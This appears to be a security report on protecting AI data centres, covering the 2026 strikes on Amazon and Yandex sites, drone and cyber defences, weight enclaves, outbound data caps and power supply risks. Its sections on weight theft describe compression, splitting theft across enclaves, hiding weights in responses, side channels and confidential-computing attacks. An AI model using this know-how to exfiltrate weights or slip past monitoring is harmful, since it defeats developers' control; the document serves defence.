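Experts estimated that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. In November Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and could not recover the rest, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), which puts the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* that Yandex has since changed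 its default backup settings.

The strikes also damaged Yandex's three supercomputers. They all use Nvidia A100 accelerators, which Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Yandex moved the machines to a new location. It also withdrew its forecast of about 20% revenue growth in 2026 but said it would keep investing, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026). Days after the third strike, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

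Amazon and Yandex used these sites largely for ordinary cloud services, so the attacks are better evidence about buildings, power and cooling than about what happens to a large training run.

### Legal status in war

The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A commercial data centre is normally a civilian object, but it can lose that protection if armed forces use it. Even then, the attacker must take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon because it supported the US military, but Business Insider could not verify this, according to the business news site PYMNTS. American forces run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude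 on Amazon's cloud, but that does not show that they used the buildings Iran hit.

### Why large sites are hard to defend

An ordinary data centre covers about 9,000 square metres, and the largest AI sites are far bigger. They are hard to hide and cannot be moved. Chan (2026) points out in *Iran’s revenge* that their guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles.

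A strong building protects only part of the site. Some cooling equipment must stand outdoors to release heat, and so must much of the equipment that brings in electricity. Many server halls may share a cooling plant, power feed or network connection, so one failure can stop thousands of undamaged accelerators. The newest AI cabinets can overheat within minutes of losing their cooling.

Many sites also depend on a public water supply. The American Security Project estimates that cooling a medium-sized data centre takes about 416 million litres of water a year, while a large one can use up to 19 million litres a day. Much of this comes from small local utilities with few IT staff. In November 2023 Iranian hackers took over control equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced its staff to run the system by hand. A data centre operator has no authority over such a utility,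 but can store water on site or install cooling that uses less water.

Network links are also vulnerable. Undersea cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents and suffer 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from fishing gear and anchors. Traffic can usually take another route, but it slows down if several cables fail together. This happened in September 2025, when cuts in the Red Sea delayed Microsoft's cloud traffic through the Middle East. Repairs need specialised ships, which may be unable to work in a war zone. In October 2026 Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

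Cutting an undersea cable harms some kinds of work more than others. A training run inside one site can continue without a foreign connection if its data are already there. A service with users overseas may slow down or stop, and the operator may be unable to send backups abroad just when the site is in danger. Several cables help only if they take separate routes and come ashore in different places.

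### The claim that a cheap attack could close a site

Data centres are also at risk in peacetime. The American Security Project reports that opponents of AI have already attacked outdoor equipment at American data centres with homemade explosives. In a survey it cites, 61% of data centre professionals named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40% in 2024.

Harris and Harris estimated that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion site for more than six months. The range combines one operator's estimate of under $20,000 for one attack with a budget of under $30,000, given in a footnote, for another.

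Because of the redactions, readers cannot tell which component is at risk or whether losing it would stop the whole site or only part of it. They also cannot tell whether the price includes planning and people as well as equipment. The security lead gave the repair estimate aloud in answer to a question, and most of the explanation that followed is redacted. Harris and Harris accept that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for parts.

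The 2026 strikes make the estimated repair time more believable. Experts estimated that Yandex would need about six months for repairs, and Amazon needed longer. The strikes do not test the price estimate, because states at war carried them out with far more resources than the operator had in mind.

The cost of a shutdown is easier to estimate. If the owner writes off a $2 billion site evenly over five years, the site loses $400 million in value each year, whether or not anyone uses it. Six idle months therefore waste $200 million and a full year $400 million, roughly 7,000 to 20,000 times the claimed cost of the attack. These figures leave out repairs, lost sales and delayed research. They are too high if part of the site keeps working or if the owner can use the accelerators elsewhere, as Yandex did with its supercomputers.

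### Spare parts

Many components have long waits, so an operator that already has a replacement can reopen much sooner. The price of the spares is unknown because the component is secret. The table assumes that a set costs $20 million and lasts five years, which is $4 million a year, and that it reduces any shutdown to one month. The last column shows how likely an attack would have to be each year for the spares to pay for themselves.

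| Shutdown without spares | Loss without spares | Loss with spares | Saving | Break-even chance of attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $200 million | $33 million | $167 million | 2.4% |
| One year | $400 million | $33 million | $367 million | 1.1% |

If the spares cost $40 million, the break-even probabilities would double. The table understates the case for buying spares, because the same parts would also help after an accident or an ordinary breakdown. A company with several similar sites could share one set of spares among them.

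Spares only help if the operator stores them far enough from the original equipment that one attack cannot destroy both, and has the cranes, vehicles and trained staff to install them. A part made for one design may not fit another. Spares also do little against repeated strikes. Amazon's Bahrain region, for example, suffered new damage in April while repairs from March were still under way. Few companies could afford to keep a spare set of accelerators, since these make up much of a site's cost and lose value quickly.

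### Siting, distance and hardening

Reducing the danger costs least before construction, when a company can still avoid flood plains, wildfire zones and likely military targets, and choose a place with more than one water source and more than one network route. The UAE's first AI site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked. Moving away from such places does not guarantee safety, since Iran's forces also threatened the AI site by name. Remote places may also have fewer engineers, weaker power supplies and slower emergency services.

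Designers can limit the damage from a single explosion or fire by putting wide gaps between buildings and giving each one its own power and cooling. They can also keep public roads and car parks away from important equipment. This layout costs more because it needs more land and longer pipes and cables. The benefit disappears if all the buildings still depend on one shared system.

Screens and walls around outdoor equipment can block the view from outside and stop thrown objects, debris and some small weapons. Screening is a sensible early purchase if Harris and Harris's source is right that simple additions would stop the cheapest attacks, but the redactions leave the cost of the more expensive versions unknown. Screens must leave room for air to circulate and for crews to reach the equipment.

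The UAE is considering blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and underground buildings, according to The Straits Times. It may put its most sensitive computers inside mountains. Rock protects servers well, and operators in the United States, China and Europe already use old mines and bunkers. But an underground site still has to remove heat and bring in electricity, so some equipment remains exposed at the surface. Excavation may also take too long for a fast-moving AI project.

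Fire protection deserves as much attention as blast protection, because much of Amazon's damage came from water. Fire-resistant walls and separate drains can keep a fire, and the water used to fight it, within one hall. The operator can also agree in advance with the local fire service how to cut power to one building without shutting down the rest. More backup power will not keep the site running if firefighters have to switch off everything, including the generators.

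### Drone defence

Operators can detect drones with radar, cameras and radio sensors, which gives staff time to take cover and start moving work elsewhere. Stopping the drones is harder. The UAE's new designs include interceptors for drones and missiles, as well as electronic jamming equipment. Jamming works only against drones that rely on radio signals for control or navigation, and it can interfere with legitimate communications nearby.

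Even a good defence can fail against a large attack. A defence with an independent 90% chance of stopping each drone has only a 35% chance of stopping all ten in a group (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per drone, the chance rises to 90%. Falling wreckage from the stopped drones can still do damage. Drone defence therefore works best together with screening and spare parts, which limit the harm from drones that get through.

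Private companies cannot provide all of a site's defences themselves. American law has generally reserved jamming and shooting down drones for government agencies, and missile defence is a job for armed forces. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework sets out what protection the US government owes to American-linked AI sites abroad. A company building in another country depends largely on that country's defences.

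### Separating building controls from office networks

An attacker can also damage a site through its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as cooling, switchgear and generators. False commands could stop the cooling pumps, and false readings could hide a fault until machines overheat. The American Security Project warns that a few vendors with opaque supply chains provide much of this equipment, and that software with known flaws is still widely used.

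The main defence is to put building controls on their own network, so that someone who steals an office worker's password cannot reach the pumps. Managers still need temperature and power readings, which a one-way gateway can send to the office network while its hardware prevents any commands from coming back. Operators can also divide the control network, so that an intruder in one building's cooling system cannot reach another's.

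Maintenance makes strict network separation difficult. Vendors often want to connect remotely to diagnose faults, and technicians bring in updates on laptops and portable drives. An operator can keep remote access switched off until needed, allow it only for a named person and a fixed time, and record everything that person does. Separation offers little protection against a dishonest technician inside the building or a component altered before delivery.

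Independent safety devices provide a second layer of protection. A simple temperature switch with no network connection can shut down servers before they overheat, even if the control software shows normal readings. Staff should also practise running the equipment by hand in case they have to, as workers at the Aliquippa waterworks did. Staff at an AI site would have much less time to react, so a safe automatic shutdown may be more realistic than keeping the site running manually.

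### Copies in other regions

For many Amazon and Yandex customers, backups determined whether a loss was temporary or permanent. A backup is useful only if the same attack cannot destroy it. Chan reports that Amazon's availability zones within a region are all within 100 km of one another. That separation is enough to protect against a local fire or flood, but not a military campaign. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that Amazon acknowledged the damage exceeded what its regional services could withstand.

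Companies need to make these copies before an attack. Yandex lost an estimated 100,000 terabytes, which would take about three months to send at 100 gigabits per second, and drones hit its second site one day after the first. Model weights are much smaller. A 4-terabyte file would take less than an hour to send at 10 gigabits per second, so an AI project can easily keep a recent copy of its most valuable file in another region.

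Each backup copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. A company can encrypt the backup and store the key elsewhere, but it must be able to retrieve the key after losing its main site. It also needs to copy the training data, code and settings, because the weights alone are not enough to resume an interrupted training run. Regular practice restorations will show whether anything is missing.

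### Spreading work over several sites

A company can spread a served model over several sites fairly easily. Each copy runs on its own group of accelerators and answers requests independently, so if one site fails, the company can send its users to another. The remaining sites must have room for the extra work. If a company has n equal sites and wants to keep full service after losing any k of them, each site can normally use at most this share of its capacity:

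(n − k) ÷ n

A company with six equally sized sites that prepares for the loss of one can use up to 83% of each site's capacity. If it loses two instead, the other four can handle 80% of the normal work, and if it loses three, the rest can handle 60%. To keep full service after losing three, it would have to leave half of every site idle. Yandex's sites differ in size, but it faced roughly this problem.

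Keeping that much capacity idle is expensive, and there is little to rent in an emergency because only about 1% of data centre capacity is available, according to the American Security Project. A cheaper plan is to decide in advance which work to drop. After an attack, a company could pause its experiments, switch some users to a smaller model and reserve the remaining accelerators for hospitals or other critical customers.

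A training run is harder to divide between sites because its accelerators all work on the same model. Groups of accelerators process different data, then combine their results to update one shared set of weights. They repeat this many thousands of times, and the fastest groups wait for the slowest. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and two sites must exchange 2 bytes for each, or 2 terabytes in total. Over a link that carries 1 terabit per second, each exchange takes 16 seconds. If the calculations between exchanges take 10 seconds, the accelerators spend more than 60% of their time waiting.

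The sites could instead exchange results after every 100 rounds of calculation, which would cut the waiting time to less than 2%. But their versions of the model would drift apart between exchanges, and the finished model might be worse. Long links also give spies more places to intercept data, and the whole run may stop if a link fails.

An attack on one site can still disrupt a training run spread across several sites. If a site is lost, engineers have to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the training state. With hourly checkpoints, they lose up to an hour of work if a copy survives elsewhere. If half the accelerators are gone, the rest of the run takes about twice as long.

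A practical compromise is for the company to keep each large training run at one site, send its checkpoints to another region, and spread smaller experiments and the models it serves more widely. The company could also reserve the right to take over accelerators at a second site if the first closes. The UAE's revised plan involves the same trade-off. Several smaller sites would be harder to knock out together than the single campus it first planned, but less convenient for training one very large model.

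## Keeping model weights inside the data centre

A thief can copy model weights without damaging the building or interrupting the service, so the owner may not notice the theft for months. Guards and walls do little to stop an intruder who comes in through the network. The owner can't keep the weights only in offline storage either, because the accelerators use them every time the model runs.

### How weights move through the four zones

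In their draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson divide the computers in an AI data centre into four zones. The data storage zone holds training data, finished weights and checkpoints. The computing zone contains the accelerators. The access zone connects the site to users and outside networks. Administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor the other three zones.

During training, the accelerators keep the weights in their high-bandwidth memory, update them after each round and regularly send checkpoints to storage. To serve a finished model, the operator copies its weights from storage into the memory of a group of accelerators. A gateway in the access zone receives each user's request and passes it to a suitable server. The accelerators read the weights to produce the answer, which goes back through the gateway.

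| Zone | Are the weights there? | How they could leak | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage | Yes, as files that the owner can encrypt | Someone copies a file or a backup | Encryption, with the key kept elsewhere |
| Computing | Yes, unencrypted while accelerators use them | Other programs or customers read the memory | Signed code and confidential computing |
| Access | No | Stolen data leaves disguised as normal traffic | Limits on outbound data and checks on answers |
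| Management | Normally no, but administrators control the machines that hold them | An attacker takes over an administrator's account or a BMC | A separate network and two-person approval |

Guo and Tomlinson warn that accelerators shared between customers may expose one customer's data to the next if software doesn't clear the memory properly. Slowing the links between accelerators would make theft harder but would also severely slow the model. According to VentureBeat, the links inside one rack of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators carry 260 terabytes per second in total. At that rate, a 1-terabyte file of weights would cross in about four milliseconds. A defender therefore has to keep these links fast and control what crosses the boundary around them.

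Some weights may not be in a data centre. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops. None of the protections below would cover these copies, so a project has to find and remove them first.

### Air gaps, enclaves and signed code

Thiergart and colleagues want everything that handles a protected model to be on an air-gapped network, with no connection to the outside. The network can still cover several data centres and offices, with encrypted lines between them. Each line needs two encryption devices from different suppliers. Their draft leaves open how to arrange backups for these devices, although work would stop if a device failed and blocked all traffic to protect the secrets.

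This network contains smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, each in a single facility. Only machines in an enclave can read a protected model's weights. Training the model, running it and studying its internal workings all require the weights, so they have to happen in an enclave. Staff elsewhere on the network can still send the model requests and receive answers.

An enclave runs only programs that the project has tested and signed. Its accelerators check the signatures themselves, so an attacker who controls the host server cannot make them run unsigned programs. Researchers cannot write and test code interactively in an enclave. An AI model there can design an experiment, but the experiment runs on confined machines outside the enclave.

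Even with signatures, an attacker might combine approved operations in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that firmware could enforce an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Another option they suggest is to merge many small operations into a few larger ones and check that these cannot leak data, separately or together. Nobody has shown that either method is practical for the full range of training and research.

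The air-gapped network also needs new data and software from outside. These first go to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools and human reviewers look for malicious content, such as training data designed to plant a backdoor. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker, so the air gap protects better against theft than against sabotage.

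### Capping outbound data

The last barrier in the SL5 design is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The equipment on the outbound link cannot exceed a fixed rate, whatever an intruder does to the software. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, because weights are far larger than the text an enclave normally needs to send.

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the link. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits per second, copying takes

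8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 1 megabit per second, it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

If a token of text takes about 32 bits, the slower link can carry about 31,000 tokens per second. That is enough for a few thousand people reading answers, but a large group of AI research agents could need more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers and combining results before they leave the data centre. They have not yet set a figure for the cap.

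A public service needs a much faster link. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each user receives about 240,000 bits of text a day. For 100 million users, that comes to 2.4 × 10¹³ bits a day, or three times the size of the model above. A user who also receives images, speech and half an hour of video takes nearly 40,000 times as much data as one who receives only text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that assemble the final output, so that little data has to leave the machines with the weights.

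A cap on outgoing data does not protect algorithmic secrets, because a page of text is about 24,000 bits and would cross the 1-megabit link in a fortieth of a second. The cap also does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the project has to control every storage device that enters or leaves.

### Compression and partial theft

Brown and colleagues found that a thief who accepts an imperfect copy, and is willing to use computing power to repair the model afterwards, could compress the weights 16 to 100 times. This would cut the time for a theft from months to days. Their ratios assume the original file uses two bytes per weight, so they are halved for a file that already uses one. The table applies their range to the same trillion-weight model.

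| Copy | Size in bits | Time at 1 megabit per second | Cap that would restore 93 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 8 trillion | 93 days | 1 megabit per second |
| Compressed 16 times | 1 trillion | 12 days | 125 kilobits per second |
| Compressed 100 times | 160 billion | Under 2 days | 20 kilobits per second |

The evidence for extreme compression comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. At roughly 16-fold compression, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test after repair training, against 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at slightly milder compression, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. For the highest ratios, the researchers measured how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, but did not test the restored model. Still, larger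 models seemed easier to compress, so a cautious defender would set the cap on the assumption that a thief will compress the weights.

Speed also affects the chance of catching the thief. If staff have a probability p of noticing the theft each day, and it takes T days, the thief remains unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

If a thief has a 1% chance of being detected each day, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 39% for a 93-day theft, 89% for a 12-day theft and 98% for a two-day theft. A slow link therefore protects much better if the project also has good monitoring. Enclaves that hold the same model also need a shared limit on outgoing data, because a thief with access to ten of them could otherwise take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in a tenth of the time.

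Stealing a tenth of the weights from one enclave would take about nine days, but a model missing most of its weights normally does not work. However, *Kraken* (2026), a study of radio emissions from AI chips, notes that thieves in many practical settings do not need every weight. For example, if a company has adapted a public model by adding a small set of its own weights, only the added weights are secret.

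### Checking what leaves

If a service needs too much bandwidth for a strict cap, the operator can instead check the model's responses, since an attacker who controls a server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model could plausibly have produced each response. Uncompromised servers can give slightly different answers to the same request, so the researchers first worked out how much variation is normal. They tested the method on public models with 3 to 30 billion weights and concluded that it could provide strong protection at little extra cost.

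The check must run on a machine that the attacker does not control, and the operator must decide how much suspicious variation justifies an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this decision with statistical tests that remain valid however often the operator looks at the results.

Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, failed against an attacker who knew about the defence. A hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was made worked better. It took a tenth of a second to add to one layer and survived some further training, but the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark cannot prevent theft, but it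 could help an owner prove that a model is stolen and find the site that leaked it.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on network links, but an accelerator has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read.

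The server first proves what hardware and software it is running, a step called attestation. Nvidia describes a service that releases the decryption key only after checking this proof. The protected part of the main processor then encrypts the weights before sending them to the accelerator. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the accelerator decrypts them in a region of its memory that hardware firewalls isolate from the rest of the server.

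This is most useful to a company that runs its model on someone else's machines. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in which the customer wants to keep data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights and the data centre's operator wants to keep out malicious code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide confidentiality into protecting the customer's data and protecting the model. Anthropic presents the technology as one part of how it secures weights.

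An approved program with a flaw can still leak weights. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of confidential computing, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. The owner also has to trust the chip's maker and encrypt any data that leaves the protected memory. Confidential computing cannot keep a model available, since an operator can switch off the machine.

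Nvidia's accelerators also rely on the protection in the server's main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) cites a series of flaws that researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's versions of this protection.

### What physical access can defeat

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from commercial trusted execution environments. Both require the attacker to attach equipment to the server, and both exploit the way current processors encrypt their main memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that fixing the underlying weakness requires new hardware.

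*AMD SEV-SNP* notes that AMD never promised protection against such attacks. The company has still added a memory check at start-up to counter a related attack, and a remote owner can see from the attestation whether the check ran. Keeping intruders away from the machines doesn't prevent every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract an important attestation secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

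*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. A project with its own site can rely on its own guards and use confidential computing mainly against remote intruders. A project that rents machines depends on the provider's guards, technicians and locks, even though it may have chosen confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can withstand physical attack, including on the cores that work with unencrypted data. Such a chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering. They also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the server cannot read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for SL5.

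### Side channels and shielding

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as radio emission or power use, that reveals what a machine is processing. These signals need no network connection, so an air gap does not block them.

The SL5 draft calls for rooms with continuous radio shielding and equipment that smooths the power supply, so that an outsider cannot learn much from the electricity the machines draw. The rooms would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety rules require them. Cabinets that process protected weights would have their own shielding. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how strong the cabinet shielding needs to be. Full government specifications may be unnecessary if the room already blocks most of the signal.

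Experts agree that side channels can reveal small secrets such as encryption keys, but disagree about whether an attacker could use them to recover a whole model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea using simulated measurements of power use with no noise, which no real attacker would have.

Under these conditions, the attacker needed fewer than ten measurements to recover a key for AES, a standard cipher, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple neural network. Neural networks use rounded numbers, so different guesses for a weight can produce the same result. The data also vary less in later layers, which gives the attacker less information.

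An approximate copy was much easier to make. A simple network with eight layers took about 5,000 measurements and one with 11 layers took 20,000, but 200,000 were not enough for a network with 21 layers. A little noise could increase the number of measurements needed a hundredfold. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than 10 million. These were small image-recognition models, whereas leading language models are far larger and run on many accelerators at once.

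*Kraken* supports the opposing view. It reports the first demonstration that a graphics card running a language model, in this case Nvidia's RTX 4090, gives off informative radio signals that an attacker can detect from beyond the card's immediate surroundings, so shielding has a real signal to block. But detecting a signal is much easier than recovering billions of weights from it, and one consumer card in a laboratory is a much simpler target than thousands of accelerators working together.

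MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that there are only a limited number of side channels and that defenders can suppress them all. Information theory helps to show what suppression can achieve. The most information that a noisy signal can carry, in bits per second, is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies it covers, in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Suppose an unshielded signal covers 1 million hertz and is as strong as the noise. It can carry at most 1 megabit per second, the same as the capped link. If shielding reduces the signal to a millionth of its strength, the maximum falls to about 1.4 bits per second. At that rate, the trillion-weight model would take about 176,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key could leak in three minutes.

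These are upper limits, and a real attacker would probably achieve far less. They show why key theft is the more serious danger at a shielded site. A project can reduce this risk by keeping keys in a separate secure component and by guarding encrypted copies of the weights as well as unencrypted ones, since a stolen key is useless without the file it opens. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect whole leading models to leak through side channels, though Qaiss and colleagues tested only one family of methods and better ones may appear.

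### RAND's inference-only design

A site that only runs finished models can be much simpler than the SL5 network. RAND's August 2026 design divides such a site into strictly separate parts and connects them with one-way links called data diodes. Requests can enter through one diode and answers can leave through another, so an outsider has no ordinary two-way connection to exploit. The outbound diode still needs a limit on how much data it sends, or a check on the contents, because it could carry weights as easily as answers.

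RAND also calls for formal verification of the most important parts. Engineers write down exactly what a component must do, then prove mathematically that its design always does it. Unlike testing, which can check only a sample of possible inputs, a proof can cover them all. But it shows only that the design meets the written requirements, so a component that handles data perfectly might still give off radio signals that the requirements don't address. Proofs are easier for small components with few features, so RAND wants purpose-built equipment.

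Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe similar choices for protecting a site against a state. Their site would tolerate delays and interruptions, run fixed software without networking, have few people inside and restrict what anyone could bring in. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature the site did not need. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has only limited benefits.

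These sites provide a less useful service because their design limits connections. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. A government could use one to analyse secret documents, but a public chatbot that searches the web and runs customers' programs needs more connections than the design allows.

Research and training are even harder to secure than inference. An inference site receives the weights once and never needs to send them out, but training changes them constantly, and the project needs off-site backups in case the site fails. The code also changes constantly, and a fault that now takes an hour to fix might take days if each change had to be tested and signed. A project could reduce the delay by developing code on smaller, less sensitive models outside the enclave, but some faults appear only at full scale.

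A project could therefore use RAND's design to protect finished models well before it can protect training to the same standard. Until then, a thief could steal a late checkpoint during training and have most of what the secure inference site was built to protect.

### The cost to distributed training

The SL5 design also limits how a project can use several sites. Thiergart and colleagues do not allow direct network links between enclaves, and any transfer too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Backing up a 4-terabyte checkpoint to another region would take about a year at 1 megabit per second, so a courier would have to carry it.

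Companies are moving in the opposite direction. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with its own fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time.

In the earlier example of training across two sites, the sites exchanged 2 terabytes after each round of calculation. Over a 1-megabit-per-second link, one exchange would take about 185 days. A courier could carry the data in a day. But if each round took ten seconds, the sites would complete 8,640 rounds between exchanges, compared with at most 100 in that example, and their versions of the model could drift much further apart.

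Some kinds of training might tolerate the delay. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, could work with one exchange a day. Each site could generate attempts on its own for a while, even if its copy of the model was slightly out of date.

If a company with three equal sites could not train a model across them, it could use only one for its largest training run, which would take about three times as long as using all three with perfect efficiency. The other two could run experiments or serve finished models. The company could also build one much larger site, but that would concentrate its accelerators in a single target and require more electricity there.

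Whether this sacrifice is necessary depends on whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state, which is not yet known. If they can, a company could allow fast links between enclaves and strictly cap only traffic to less secure areas. Until this is known, a project planning for SL5 should avoid depending on training across sites, because it may not be able to move its accelerators later.

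### Copying a model through its outputs

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. They send the model many requests and train their own model on the answers. Guo and Tomlinson call this a distillation attack and note that Anthropic has reported cases. Brown and colleagues say that the copies usually perform significantly worse than the original.

Limiting bandwidth hardly helps against a rival that learns from the model's answers. A billion tokens of answers are about 32 billion bits, or 0.4% of the size of the trillion-weight model, and would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in about nine hours. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording requests and answers so that the operator can look for suspicious patterns. The operator can also limit how much each customer receives and withhold the model's written reasoning, to give a rival less to learn from. A patient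 rival can still spread its requests over many accounts, and strict limits would inconvenience honest customers.

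## Keeping the data centre supplied with electricity

An AI project that protects its chips, buildings and weights can still lose months of work to a power failure. The fault may be at a power station, on a transmission line, in the site's own substation or inside the building. Backup equipment works well for short interruptions, but damage to a part that takes years to replace is a much harder problem.

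### From power station to rack

Generators in a power station produce electricity at up to about 25,000 volts. A step-up transformer raises this to several hundred thousand volts for the journey, because lines waste less energy at a higher voltage. If a line with resistance R carries power P at voltage V, it loses roughly this much power as heat:

(P ÷ V)² × R

At ten times the voltage, the loss is a hundred times smaller.

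At the other end of the transmission line, large power transformers in a substation lower the voltage again. A big AI site usually has its own substation. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that control each circuit, can cut off a faulty section before it damages the rest. Smaller transformers beside the buildings lower the voltage further. The electricity then reaches the racks through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that takes over at once if the mains fails.

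The table gives typical figures for each kind of backup, though sites vary.

| Backup | Time to take over | How long it lasts at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in each server's power supply | None | About a hundredth of a second |
| UPS batteries | Milliseconds | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Large battery plant | Under a second | 2 to 4 hours |
| Diesel generators | 10 to 30 seconds | 1 to 2 days on stored fuel |

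Diesel generators can run for longer if fuel keeps arriving, but a 1-gigawatt site would need about 6 million litres a day, or 200 tanker loads of 30,000 litres. This assumes that the site uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day and that its generators produce about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre. An operator can make the fuel last longer by saving a checkpoint, then pausing the training runs and keeping power only for cooling, storage and the most important served models.

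Generators and UPS batteries come in fairly small standard units, so an operator can often rent or replace a few. Large power transformers, high-voltage breakers and large gas turbines have no quick substitute.

### The wait for transformers and turbines

Manufacturers build each large power transformer to order, for a particular voltage and site. A transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes and need a special rail wagon or road transporter. American buyers waited two to four years for one in 2024, compared with months in 2020, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a panel that advises the US president.

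The transformer shortage has stopped getting worse. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) forecasts that factories will add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of annual transformer capacity in 2026, led by the United States. (A gigavolt-ampere is roughly enough to supply a gigawatt.) Power Peak Digest, summarising Rystad's figures, reports that prices and waits have barely risen over the past year. *Making the connection* (2025), by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives average waits for mid-2025.

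Estimates of the wait for a gas turbine conflict. In *5-year waits and rising costs*, Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, puts the wait for a large turbine at more than five years. Mitsubishi Power is signing contracts for delivery in 2031 to 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Siemens Energy said in April that it was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026), but EUCI reports that it later gave a wait of about three years. The two Siemens Energy figures may refer to different models, since the company has been adding factory capacity for medium-sized turbines.

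| Equipment | Reported wait for a new order |
|---|---|
| Most power transformers | Over 12 months (Rystad Energy, May 2026) |
| Largest power transformers | Over 24 months (Rystad Energy, May 2026); 3 to 6 years in some cases (Power Peak Digest) |
| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks (Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025) |
| Step-up transformers for power stations, average | 143 weeks (Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025) |
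| Switchgear, average | 44 weeks (Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025) |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 2 to 3 years in Europe and North America (Power Peak Digest) |
| Large gas turbines | About 3 years to more than 5 |
| Smaller gas turbines | 18 to 36 months (Noble, 2026) |

Wood Mackenzie estimated that America would import 80% of its power transformers in 2025 and half of the smaller ones used in local distribution. Three companies make most large gas turbines (GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Power in Japan), so most countries have to import them.

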